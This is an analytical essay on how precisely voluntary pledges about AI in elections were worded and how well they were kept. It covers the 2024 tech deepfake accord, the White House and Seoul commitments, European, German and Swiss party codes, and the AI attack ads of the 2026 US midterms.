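The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) lists seven goals, followed by eight steps that the companies "commit to". The well-known phrase "reasonable precautions" comes from the first goal, in which signatories aim at "researching, investing in, and/or deploying" such precautions. A company that only researched them would therefore still comply with the text.

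The table gives the main wording of each step. The last column is an interpretation of the smallest failure by a company that would break it.

| Step | Main wording | Clear breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology to identify AI content | "supporting the development"; "working toward attaching" machine-readable labels, "as appropriate" | Doing no such work |
| 2. Risks of the company's own models | "assessing models in scope" | Assessing none |
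| 3. Finding deceptive content on its platforms | "seeking to detect" | Not looking |
| 4. Dealing with what it finds | "seeking to appropriately address" | Ignoring known cases |
| 5. Helping other companies | "sharing best practices"; "exploring pathways" to share tools | Sharing nothing |
| 6. Informing the public | "providing transparency", "for instance" by publishing policies | Publishing nothing |
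| 7. Consulting outside experts | "continuing to engage" | Ending all contact |
| 8. Educating voters | "supporting efforts" | Supporting none |

No step obliges a company to withhold, withdraw or disable anything. The second step is the firmest, but a company can assess its models without disclosing the results. The fourth applies only to content that a company has detected, so a platform that searches less has less to deal with. Perhaps the most definite wording is that platforms "will pay attention to context", and in particular to satire and political expression, but this protects content instead of restricting it.

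Informed readers disagreed about whether the companies had promised to take deepfakes down. O'Brien and Swenson wrote that the companies "aren't committing to ban or remove deepfakes". The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, thought the pledges did include removing deceptive content when needed. The accord's text fits the first reading better, since the only measures it names under step 4 are publishing policies and giving users context. But "appropriately address" could mean either, so it is unclear whether a platform that left a labelled deepfake online would have broken its promise.

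The election deepfake accord assigns its commitments to a loosely defined "we". All 27 companies agreed to the same eight steps, although they included chatbot developers, social networks, security firms and Arm, which designs computer processors. They agreed to manage risks "in line with their own policies and practices", so a company can reduce its obligations by changing its policies. The campaigns and foreign agencies that might commission deepfakes were not parties to the accord.

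The accord also covered only audio, video and images, not text, and it excluded research models and products mainly for businesses. Unfortunately, this left out chatbots that give voters wrong answers in writing, a failure that outsiders can measure quite easily. *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025), an article on the law and policy site Just Security, cites research by the Center for Democracy & Technology and others in which leading chatbots gave incorrect information on more than a third of election questions.

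The companies committed to the steps "through 2024". Just Security describes a one-year term ending in February 2025, but taken literally, the phrase means the term ended on December 31, 2024. Either way, the accord barely applied, if at all, to Germany's federal election, which came about a week after the 2025 Munich conference.

Companies could meet step 6, on reporting, by publishing a policy, giving an update on research or telling the public about some other action. It set no dates, figures or format. Soon after the signing, the Brennan Center called this lack of reporting and benchmarks the accord's greatest weakness. It wanted each company to report monthly on things such as how much AI content it had removed, how often it had blocked users, how many people worked on the problem and how much it spent. The companies could have reported all this without agreeing on what counts as an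 unacceptable deepfake.

### The Brennan Center's assessment

A year after the signing, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed how the companies had done, based on three opportunities they had to report progress. In May 2024 Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories to ask what they were doing. The accord's website published progress updates in September, and in December the Brennan Center asked all 27 companies for more information.

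About 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information. Fewer than half reported on either of the other two occasions, and only twelve answered the Brennan Center. Six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Across the three occasions, the companies that reported covered an average of 66.4 percent of the eight commitments.

The researchers rated whether each company's reports showed that it had met, partly met or not met each commitment. They then combined each company's best ratings from the three occasions. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok reported progress on several commitments, but many ratings for all companies were only partial. X, for example, told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without saying what they did. Stability AI, which makes an image generator, cited its membership of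 an industry initiative as evidence that it was helping other companies.

The assessment measures what companies wrote, not what they did. The researchers accepted every claim as true without checking any independently, and they rated a commitment "not met" if a company did not report on it. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) attributes 65.5 percent of the "not met" ratings to companies that had sent no report on that occasion, and the rest to reports that skipped a commitment. Anthropic received one because its letter to Warner covered seven commitments but left out public education. A company that worked hard but wrote little could therefore be rated worse than one that sent a detailed letter nobody checked.

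The researchers rated Google's public education commitment higher based on its reply to Warner than on its update for the accord's website. In the update, Google said in general terms that it supported media literacy, and they rated the commitment as partly met. In the reply, Google mentioned election information panels and €25 million for media literacy, and they rated the commitment as met.

Loose wording also affected the ratings directly. The researchers applied less scrutiny where a commitment used phrases such as "this might include" than where it used "by sharing best practices". That seems fair, since no company should fail for leaving out an optional example, but it made more vaguely worded commitments easier to meet.

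Despite these limits, the assessment showed fairly clearly that more than half of the signatories, which had all promised transparency, did not answer when the Brennan Center asked them for more information. Their silence was probably not a breach, because a company that had published a policy somewhere could say it had been transparent enough.

### What was left for the 2026 midterms

The signatories do not appear to have renewed the election deepfake accord together. The Munich Security Conference lists a February 2025 roundtable on the accord's future but no new text. AI executives signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, but it concerned the safety of frontier models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so it did not replace the deepfake accord.

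In a letter released in March 2026, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*, Sen. Mark Warner asked 17 companies to commit publicly to a list of measures. He called the earlier voluntary efforts imperfect but counted them among "the only meaningful interventions" available before the midterms. Eight of the 17 companies, including Midjourney, Canva and Reddit, are not listed as signatories of the accord. Some of his requests, such as a public database of manipulated media that broke a platform's rules, would have been much easier to check than anything in the accord.

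What followed was a set of separate company plans, which Bernard (2026) compared in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. As of June:

- OpenAI had published a midterm plan that included watermarks on generated media and a tool for checking images. It also decided to take no political advertising in this election cycle.
- Anthropic had published a plan too, but it offers no models that make images, audio or video, so the deepfake promises hardly apply to it.
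- Google had updated its elections page, which described watermarking and detection but not the safeguards that stop people from making deceptive content with its tools.
- Meta described labels for AI content on its platforms, with nothing on safeguards for its own AI models.
- Microsoft, which had made several commitments on political deepfakes before the 2024 elections, did not appear to have updated them.

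OpenAI's plan built on the 2024 commitments, though parts of it repackaged earlier announcements, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms*. The decision on advertising is the only item in this list worded as firmly as "will not", so anyone who saw a political advertisement in ChatGPT before the midterms could have reported a breach. OpenAI's rules for its users were less clear. Bernard notes that its formal policy banned any use for political campaigning, while the midterm plan banned only "scaled campaign messaging" and suggested that campaigns could use the products in other ways. A candidate who used ChatGPT to draft a single leaflet might therefore break the formal policy while complying with the midterm plan.

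Complaints grew as the midterms approached. In June, civil society groups appealed to technology executives in *A Call to Tech Companies* (Verified Voting, 2026). In August, 18 lawmakers objected to Meta's retreat from its election safeguards (Congressman Kevin Mullin, *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta's Rollback of Election Safeguards*, 2026). By October, Democrats were warning technology companies about "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*, 2026). Warner wrote to 25 companies and accused them of breaking a promise to take down or clearly label AI-made election fakes. "They have hugely failed at this," he told reporters (Belmore, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*, 2026).

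The accord is weak support for Warner's accusation, though he may be right about how the companies behaved. Its steps had expired nearly 22 months earlier, so a signatory that did less in 2026 than in 2024 did not breach it. Even while the steps applied, "appropriately address" did not clearly mean "take down or label". Companies could still have broken any firmer promises they had made individually.

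### The 2023 White House commitments

Ten of the accord's first 20 signatories had already signed the White House commitments. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments cover testing models by attacking them (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, paying outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-made content, public reporting, research on social risks, and using AI on major problems such as climate change. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

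The companies said they would follow the White House commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments therefore don't expire at the end of a calendar year, but they also set no deadline for companies to fulfill them.

The scope of the White House commitments was unclear from the beginning. The July text applied to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and gave examples including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Taken literally, it covered none of the models then on sale, and it might never apply to a company whose new models trailed its rivals'. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signing company's previous best.

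In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the eight commitments measurable by dividing them into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, giving 480 scores in total. A company received one point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and zero otherwise.

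Two of the researchers made each decision separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 76 percent. They said a main source of disagreement was ambiguity in the wording and in how it applied to each company. Voters and journalists can hardly be expected to recognise a breach when two people who had studied the text and used the same indicators differed on almost one decision in four.

Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52 percent in their published abstract. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The average for securing model weights was only 17 percent. That average includes Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, but a results table in the paper gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to only 23 percent.

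### What a low score means

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so the company may have broken its promise or simply not disclosed what it did. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have kept the other seven without leaving any public evidence.

A company's silence is stronger evidence on some subjects than on others. Companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights, since the description could help a thief, so the 17 percent is poor evidence that they left their weights unprotected. Some disclosure is evidently possible, though, since each of the three indicators on weights was met by at least one company. The average for paying outsiders to report flaws was also low, at 34 percent, and that is harder to excuse. A company that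 wants such reports has to advertise the reward, so one that doesn't mention a reward probably doesn't offer one.

High scores can mislead too. The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-made audio and images. But only eight of the 16 companies developed models that produce such content, and most of the others got full scores because they had no such content to mark, since every company had signed essentially the same text, whatever its business. Some companies likewise had few model weights of their own to protect.

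Companies also earned points for behaviour that the pledge may not have changed. All 16 reported what their models could do, as any company does when it advertises a product, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. Meta earned a point on "protecting children" for working with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company also did something that worked against it. They had little choice, because the pledge sets no standard for how much protection is enough.

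Companies also had room to interpret the wording when they judged their own compliance. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues required more than public disclosure. Salesforce cited its scheme for rewarding people who report flaws, but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems. Neither company was clearly lying, since the text can be read in more than one way.

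### Early and late signatories

Companies that signed earlier scored much higher.

| Date signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

Apple had only about five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so its score is not really comparable. Since the first two groups both had more than 15 months, Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. That would be the same selection problem as with the IMF's rules on payments. The study can't rule it out, because its automated search covered company actions from the start of 2023, six months before anyone signed.

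The date of signing may not matter much. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced AI, and those six averaged 74.4 percent. The seventh, Inflection, did not belong and scored 36.7 percent, below the average of the September group. One company is thin evidence, but it suggests that the early group did well because it consisted mostly of large developers that already published a lot about their models. The Forum also issued technical reports partly meant to help members meet voluntary commitments, so membership itself could have helped.

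### A promise with a date

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Like the White House commitments, most of the text is vague, with broad aims on managing risk, accountability and transparency. But the companies also promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. These are policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

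An outsider can check this promise without the company's help, by seeing whether the company had a public framework on the day of the summit. The check doesn't require 30 indicators, and a company that published nothing has broken the promise. The rule on oil tankers' ballast tanks had the same advantage.

Because the clause sets a date, readers can check whether a company published a document on time, but not whether the document is any good or whether the company withheld any AI tools. A company could technically keep its promise by publishing a few pages of general principles. It could also publish a strict framework and weaken it the following year.

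### Is loose wording the price of wide membership?

The usual defence of vague pledges is that stricter ones would attract fewer signatories. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the elections accord was not meant to impose "a straitjacket on everybody", and that each company "quite rightly" had its own content policies. O'Brien and Swenson also thought the vagueness had probably helped to attract such a diverse group. This is plausible, particularly for X, which would probably not have signed an accord that required it to remove deepfakes. Wide membership matters because a deepfake that one platform blocks can spread on another.

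The election deepfake accord has twenty-seven signatories, but it covers much less than that number implies because hardly anyone can break a text so loosely worded. The loose wording also failed to bring in every important company, since Midjourney did not sign. Vague promises do little to help a company that would gladly hold back if its rivals did, because it can't tell from "seeking to" what those rivals will actually do.

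The accord did make the companies easier to scrutinize. It gave Warner a list of companies to question and a reason to expect answers, and most of them replied. It also gave the Brennan Center a common list of promises to compare them against. But this scrutiny depended on Warner and the Brennan Center choosing to follow up, because the text did not provide for it.

Clegg's argument justifies a phrase like "appropriately address", because companies with different views on satire or political speech need some freedom over what to remove. It does not explain why they couldn't each report how many deepfakes they had found and what they had done about them under their own policies. Two options would leave those policies unchanged. Just Security points to the Santa Clara Principles, an existing standard for social media companies that covers figures on enforcement and the accuracy of automated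 decisions. The Brennan Center suggests that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits.

The Seoul commitments are evidence against the defence too. All 16 signatories, including Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish a framework by a set date. They could agree to this because each company was free to decide what its framework would say. A pledge can also attract many signatories and still be precise if it gives companies different duties. Wang and colleagues note that the White House did this in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, where Meta's and Microsoft's obligations reflected the different platforms they run.

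Vague verbs may therefore be acceptable where they let many companies sign despite honest disagreement about what to forbid. The missing reports are harder to justify that way, and some companies may have signed precisely because nobody would be able to check whether they complied.

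## Party pledges on bots, deepfakes and hacked material

The technology companies' accord did not bind the campaigns that might commission deepfakes. Some political parties have also made pledges, most of them far more precise than anything the companies signed. European, German and Swiss parties all promised to label or declare AI-generated content. Anyone can check whether they do, and where researchers checked, they found almost no labels.

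### The European Parliament code of 2024

Ten European political parties, which are alliances of national parties, signed International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* on April 9, 2024, two months before the vote. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, wrote it with the parties and the European Commission. Its third clause covers hacked material, deepfakes and bots:

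- 3a rules out "falsified, fabricated, doxed or stolen data or material", which would include hacked emails.
- 3b rules out deceptive audio, images or video that fake a candidate or official, whether or not AI made them. It also allows AI-generated content only if the party clearly labels it.
- 3c rules out "fake accounts or automatic bots to manipulate voter opinions".

The label rule in 3b covers more than the ban on fakes. An AI-generated picture of a tractor needs a label even though it deceives nobody about a candidate. The rule is also easier to apply, because nobody has to decide whether a picture is deceptive.

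The code has no penalties, so a party that broke it risked only bad publicity. Signatories promised to remove any of their own content that broke the rules, cooperate with independent observers and hold a review after the election. International IDEA put the text online so that journalists, researchers and voters could track compliance.

Early reports disagreed on whether Identity and Democracy (ID), the far-right alliance, had signed. ANSA, the Italian news agency, reported that ID had said it would not adhere to the code. The Brussels Times' *EU strengthens rules on campaigning ahead of 2024 elections* (2024) reported that it had signed off camera. The published code lists ID among the ten, so it almost certainly signed. But the confusion probably made the promise even easier to break, since voters who had read that ID refused to sign would hardly blame it for breaking the code.

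### One label among dozens of images

Two months later, the online disinformation research group DFRLab reported in *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) that ID had used the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion dozens of times since at least autumn 2023. The pictures showed migrants "invading" the EU, tractors at farmers' protests and unflattering versions of EU politicians, and only one carried a label.

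DFRLab concluded that nearly all of these posts violated the code, which goes slightly too far. Some were published in October 2023, six months before ID signed, so publishing them did not break the code. A better argument is that ID breached the code by leaving these old images online without labels, because it had promised to remove violating content "without delay".

Many of the posts that clearly date from after the signing came from ID's member parties. Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister and the leader of Lega, posted AI images between May 22 and June 4. One, of a pregnant man, had 612,000 views. A campaign website created by France's Rassemblement National used at least three AI images to illustrate its petitions.

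It isn't clear that Lega or Rassemblement National had promised anything. The code binds the European parties and "any member parties signing up to it". The European parties had promised only to encourage their members to sign or observe it. When The Brussels Times asked about national parties, International IDEA had just received its first confirmation, from Finland's Christian Democrats. Unless Lega and Rassemblement National signed separately, they could say that the label rule never applied to them. The code therefore seemed to cover almost all the European parties, but the national parties, which do most of the campaigning, didn't have to join.

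DFRLab knew of no consequences for ID or its members when it published its findings, just after the election.

Romano, Schueler and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Elections*, looked at France more systematically. Working for the research group AI Forensics, they searched the official websites and social media accounts of 38 French parties and coalitions from May 1 to June 28, 2024. They found 51 posts with AI images, from five parties:

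| Party | Posts with AI images | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Reconquête | 33 | 0 |
| Les Patriotes | 9 | 0 |
| Rassemblement National | 7 | 0 |
| L'Alliance Rurale | 1 | 0 |
| Union des Démocrates et Indépendants | 1 | 0 |

The platforms hadn't added labels either. All 51 posts were on Facebook, Instagram or X, whose owners had signed the technology companies' accord a few months earlier. The true number is probably higher, because Romano and colleagues left out images they suspected but could not confirm with detection tools.

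They describe the images as at odds with the European code but, like DFRLab, do not show that any of these national parties had signed it. Their findings are therefore better evidence of how few campaigns the code reached than of broken promises. Rassemblement National also stopped using AI images after the European vote, but the code did not cover the French legislative election that followed, so it probably wasn't the reason the party stopped.

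### The German agreement of December 2024

German parties made a more exact promise before the federal election of February 2025. Their agreement, the SPD's *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* (roughly, "agreement on a fair federal election campaign"), has two clauses on AI:

- The parties will label AI-generated images, video and sound with the words "KI-generierter Inhalt" ("AI-generated content"). The label must be unmistakable, impossible to overlook and inseparable from the content.
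- They will not use deepfake technology to put words in political competitors' mouths that those competitors never said.

Six parties signed, according to *Richtlinien für die Kommunikation politischer Parteien in den sozialen Medien* (2025), a briefing from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). They were the Social Democrats (SPD), the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU), the Greens, the Free Democrats and the Left. The same six had agreed on a code for the European election the year before.

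The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW) did not sign. The AfD's absence was at least partly the signatories' choice, because they used the same document to rule out any cooperation with it. They had good political reasons for that, but it meant the labelling rule did not bind the party that turned out to use AI images most.

If one party thought another had broken the agreement, it was supposed to raise the matter with the other party's managers. The agreement didn't require anyone to publish the complaint or the answer, and it set no penalty like the one Brown and Warren agreed to.

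### What the signatories did

Geise, Luther and colleagues (2025), in *A new face of political advertising*, collected everything that the main German parties and their youth wings posted on Instagram in the last six weeks of the campaign. They judged 68 of the 1,868 images (3.6 percent) to be AI-made. They also checked the accompanying text for disclosures of AI use, and found no labels.

| Account | Signed the agreement? | Images judged AI-made |
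|---|---|---|
| AfD | No | 39 |
| BSW | No | 3 |
| CSU | Yes | 8 |
| Other signatory parties | Yes | 3 |
| Jusos (SPD youth wing) | Parent party did | 13 |
| Linksjugend (youth wing linked to the Left) | Parent party did | 2 |

Geise and colleagues do not give a total for the other signatories. The table's figure of three comes from subtracting the AfD, BSW and CSU images from the 53 on party accounts.

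The AfD had made no pledge, so it did not break one. The signatories posted 11 unlabelled AI images on their own accounts, and each was a breach. The youth wings are harder to judge because the agreement commits the parties that signed it, and a party could argue that its youth wing runs its own campaign. A voter scrolling through Instagram would probably see that distinction as an excuse.

Some of the 68 images may not be AI-made. Geise and colleagues ran the images their coders suspected through two detection tools, which score an image from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.77 with one tool and 0.02 with the other, so they discarded both and relied on human judgement. The signatories broke the label clause unless the coders were wrong about all 11 images. The coders may also have missed convincing AI images, so there may have been more breaches.

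The study shows no breach of the deepfake clause, but it is weak evidence that the signatories kept it. Geise and colleagues did not record whether an image made a rival appear to say something they had not said. They covered only the Instagram accounts of parties and youth wings, so they would have missed a fake video on a candidate's own account or on TikTok. They do describe a clumsy AI collage, posted by the AfD, with two figures of Friedrich Merz, the CDU's candidate for chancellor.

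If the signatories did keep the deepfake clause while ignoring the label clause, one plausible reason is that the label clause is easier to break by accident. Someone who runs a party's account has to remember to label every AI image, whereas making a deepfake of a rival takes a deliberate decision. A deepfake also has a victim, who knows he never said those words and has every reason to complain, while an unlabelled picture of a happy commuter harms nobody in particular. It is also possible that none of the six parties ever wanted to use deepfakes, so the clause made no difference to what they did.

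Competitive pressure is a poor explanation for the missing labels. About half of the AfD's images were AI-made throughout the campaign, but its rivals did not rush to catch up. They also gained very little from leaving the labels off. For example, one of the Jusos' images, which promised punctual public transport and showed a bench that changed from yellow plastic to brown wood, would have made the same point with a label.

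The parties apparently didn't think the promise was worth even the small effort of adding a label, which fits poorly with the idea that parties keep easy promises. Downs and colleagues would expect good compliance with such a shallow commitment, but their argument depends on how the gain from cheating compares with the loss that follows, and here the loss was close to zero.

### Who refused in Switzerland

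Five Swiss parties had signed a stricter code before the October 2023 federal election: the Social Democrats, the Centre, the Greens, the Green Liberals and the Protestant Party. They promised to declare any use of AI in their campaigns and not to use it in "negative" campaigns that attack opponents (Swissinfo, *Swiss political parties agree to limit use of AI ahead of elections*, 2023).

The Greens' president, Balthasar Glättli, had proposed that all parties give up AI in negative campaigns. The Radical-Liberals and the Swiss People's Party refused, and they gave several reasons:

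- The Radical-Liberals called the ban on AI in negative campaigns "absurd", because a designer could get the same effect with Photoshop.
- Both parties thought that nobody could say exactly what counts as a negative campaign.
- Peter Keller, the People's Party's general secretary, said that anyone who uses AI crudely gets caught and pays the price anyway.
- Franz Grüter, a member of parliament for the same party, objected that a code between parties would not stop private individuals or other political actors. Swissinfo's *Swiss political parties, election campaigns and AI* reported this when Glättli first made his proposal.

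Grüter's objection is the best of these, and the American midterms later confirmed it. The point about definitions is fair but overstated, since most attack advertisements are easy to recognise. Keller's argument is weak because it covers only crude uses, and the worrying ones are those that nobody catches.

The Radical-Liberals also had something to give up by signing. They had released an AI-made campaign poster in July 2023, while most of the signatories were barely using AI. When Swiss public radio surveyed the parties earlier that year, the Greens and Green Liberals were using ChatGPT for research, the Social Democrats had run initial tests, and the Centre used no AI at all. This fits the idea that parties sign pledges when they have little to give up, but it doesn't explain why the People's Party, which did not use AI either, refused to sign.

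The Radical-Liberals separately promised to avoid "abusive" uses such as deepfakes, so more parties made that narrower commitment than signed the Swiss code. Nobody seems to have published a systematic check of whether the five signatories complied, so the code can't be counted as either kept or broken. It is still useful evidence about who signs and who refuses.

### Hacked material: a pledge by one side

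The American parties came close to a joint pledge not to use hacked material in the 2018 midterms. Two years earlier, Russian hackers had broken into the servers of the House Democrats' campaign committee, the DCCC. Its Republican counterpart, the NRCC, then used a hacked document in an advertisement against Randy Perkins, a Democratic candidate in Florida. The chairmen of the two committees began negotiating the pledge in July 2018.

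The talks collapsed in early September, and the DCCC alone pledged never to seek out stolen information or to use "known stolen hacked information", whatever the source. Defense One's *Republicans Balk at Democrats’ Pledge to Snub Hackers* (2018) gives both sides' accounts of the failure. An NRCC official said that the two sides had been close to agreement, but that a major sticking point was material the press had already reported, which the Democrats' text still ruled out using. The Republicans wanted a broader statement about how the press should handle hacked material.

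That disagreement was about how much a campaign would give up by making the pledge. A campaign gives up little by promising not to seek out stolen emails, but far more by promising not to discuss emails that the press has already covered widely. Campaigns were in roughly that position in 2016.

The NRCC official also complained that the Democrats kept threatening to go to the press, and called the pledge "a PR stunt". The DCCC replied that it had waited three months. The NRCC official added, "We don't need a pledge to do what we planned to do already." If that was true, signing would have had almost no downside for the NRCC except giving its opponents a public relations win. The NRCC's advertisement against Perkins makes the claim harder to believe.

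The DCCC's pledge was clearer than most, but it had gaps. Defense One took it to mean that Democratic House candidates would not use stolen documents, but the text binds only "the committee". It also covers only material "known" to be stolen, so a campaign could use a document as long as it didn't ask where the document came from. Outsiders would notice a hacked email in a television advertisement, but not one that a researcher read in private to decide which questions to ask.

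It is also hard to tell whether the pledge worked, because there doesn't seem to be a public case in 2018 in which the DCCC had damaging hacked material about a Republican and didn't use it. The most informative example comes from 2016 and involved no pledge. Hackers had released unflattering material about the opponent of Ryan Costello, a Republican congressman. Vince Galko, a consultant to Costello's campaign, told Defense One that the campaign decided not to use it as soon as news broke that a foreign actor had probably stolen it. He also pointed out that a campaign can't be sure such documents are genuine, so the campaign held back partly because using the material was risky.

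### Deepfake advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Eight years later, again only one party held back, this time from using deepfakes. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, released a 30-second video in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer grinned and repeated "Every day gets better for us" about the government shutdown (WBAA, 2025). NOTUS reported that the quotation was real and that the NRSC had added a small watermark in the corner. Schumer had earlier endorsed Fowler's AI pledge for candidates.

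In March 2026, the NRSC did the same to James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. The Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) describes a video of nearly a minute and a half in which a fake Talarico reads out the real Talarico's old social media posts and comments on them. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) quotes one comment, "So true. So true."

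By autumn such advertisements were common. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), from a research group that tracks political advertising, counted at least 164 advertisements that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI by early September. By October 11 the group had found 220, with $137 million spent on them. Spending over the whole campaign reached $187 million, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), and 90 percent of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. Spending on such advertisements in the 2024 elections had been below $50,000.

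These figures include advertisements that do not fake anyone, and they are probably too low because AI use can be hard to spot. Only 27 percent of the 220 advertisements carried a disclaimer, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026).

No federal law specifically regulated deepfakes in political advertisements. In *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, Solender (2026) counted four states that prohibited certain deepfakes in these advertisements and 27 more that required some form of disclosure. In most of the country, a pledge could therefore have gone well beyond what the law required.

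How much a pledge added would have depended on its wording. None of the European codes applied in the United States, but comparing them with four of the American advertisements shows how the codes differ. The verdicts are interpretations and treat each sponsor as if it had signed.

| Advertisement | European code | German agreement | Swiss code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRSC's Schumer: real words, small watermark | Probably a breach, since it fakes an official | Breaks the label clause but not the deepfake clause | Breach |
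| Michigan candidate Abdul El-Sayed in a fabricated family photo, with written and spoken disclosure | Breach if the photo is deceptive despite the disclosure | Allowed, if the label is prominent enough | Breach |
| Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro with invented words, including a statement that AI made the advertisement | Debatable, since it is openly artificial | Breaks the deepfake clause | Breach |
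| A Tooth Fairy who can't find the cash to give to children in the New York of its governor, Kathy Hochul | Allowed with a clear label | Allowed with a label | Breach |

The German deepfake clause covers only words that the victim never said, so it would have allowed the NRSC to animate Schumer's real quotation with a larger label. The Swiss rule is by far the easiest to apply, but, as the Radical-Liberals rightly argued, it also forbids images that deceive nobody, such as one of the Tooth Fairy.

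A pledge by the parties or candidates would also not have covered much of the advertising. Outside groups paid for the El-Sayed advertisement, for a series that showed Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia getting beauty treatments, and for several deepfakes of Zach Dembo, a congressional candidate in Kentucky. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), such groups accounted for 77 percent of advertising spending in the Texas Senate race in the two weeks to October 11. A pledge by Talarico and his opponent, Ken Paxton, not to use deepfakes would not have applied to that spending.

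### Restraint without a pledge

Democrats mostly did not do the same. In April, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that the party, with few exceptions, was not using AI in advertisements. Republican sponsors accounted for 88 percent of the spending that the Wesleyan researchers had found by October 11, so Democrats and all other sponsors spent at most about $17 million of that total.

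This does not seem to have resulted from a public pledge. The Democratic National Committee did have an internal policy on which AI tools its staff could use. It barred ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. Axios attributed the party's slower adoption of AI to worries about privacy and jobs.

By October, Democrats were also using their restraint as a campaign strategy. They used Republicans' AI advertisements to argue that Republicans didn't care about the truth, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026). Tech Times UK reported that Talarico told viewers in one advertisement that he didn't need AI because the truth about Paxton was "bad enough". Another of his advertisements carried the line "made by humans — not AI".

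Schumer had predicted that candidates who refused Fowler's pledge would lead the rest to behave as badly. In 2026 that mostly did not happen, even though one side spent well over $100 million on AI advertisements. The most likely explanation is that Democrats did not see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If a campaign believes that a deepfake will lose it more votes than it gains, it does best to avoid using one, with or without a pledge and whatever its opponent does.

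This kind of restraint could end quickly, because a Democratic strategist who decides in 2028 that deepfakes win votes will have no broken promise to explain. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that some Democrats hoped to require disclosure of AI use if they retook Congress, so they evidently don't want to depend on restraint.

The midterms also illustrate the selection problem. The Democratic committees showed restraint with deepfakes without having signed a pledge. If they had signed one in 2025, many observers would now credit it for that restraint.

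A strictly worded pledge can also easily put the victim of a deepfake in breach. In one advertisement, Talarico walks through a warehouse full of televisions playing the Republicans' AI videos of him. The European code forbids "producing, using, or disseminating" deceptive fakes of candidates, so, read literally, it would have prohibited him from showing voters what his opponents had done.

### Why bot pledges are harder to check than image pledges

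DFRLab, AI Forensics and Geise and colleagues all checked parties' use of AI images within weeks or months of an election. Nobody seems to have produced a comparable count for the European code's clause on bots, probably more because bots are hard to find than because the parties behaved well.

The main difference is whether it is clear who is behind a post. When the CSU posts an AI image on its own Instagram account, the party is clearly responsible. Romano and colleagues worked through a list of official accounts, which would not include bots that a party runs secretly. The German agreement has a clause against using fake accounts to conceal who is behind a message, but to prove a breach, an investigator would have to show that the party was behind the accounts.

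DFRLab reported that one X account, @UrticaUrtica, wrote nine of the ten most shared posts under a hashtag attacking Valérie Hayer, the French governing party's lead candidate. DFRLab treated the account as an individual outside the code, but posts from an account secretly run by a party could look exactly the same. Images that supporters make are easier to deal with, because a party becomes responsible for them once it shares them. Les Patriotes repeatedly shared other users' pictures.

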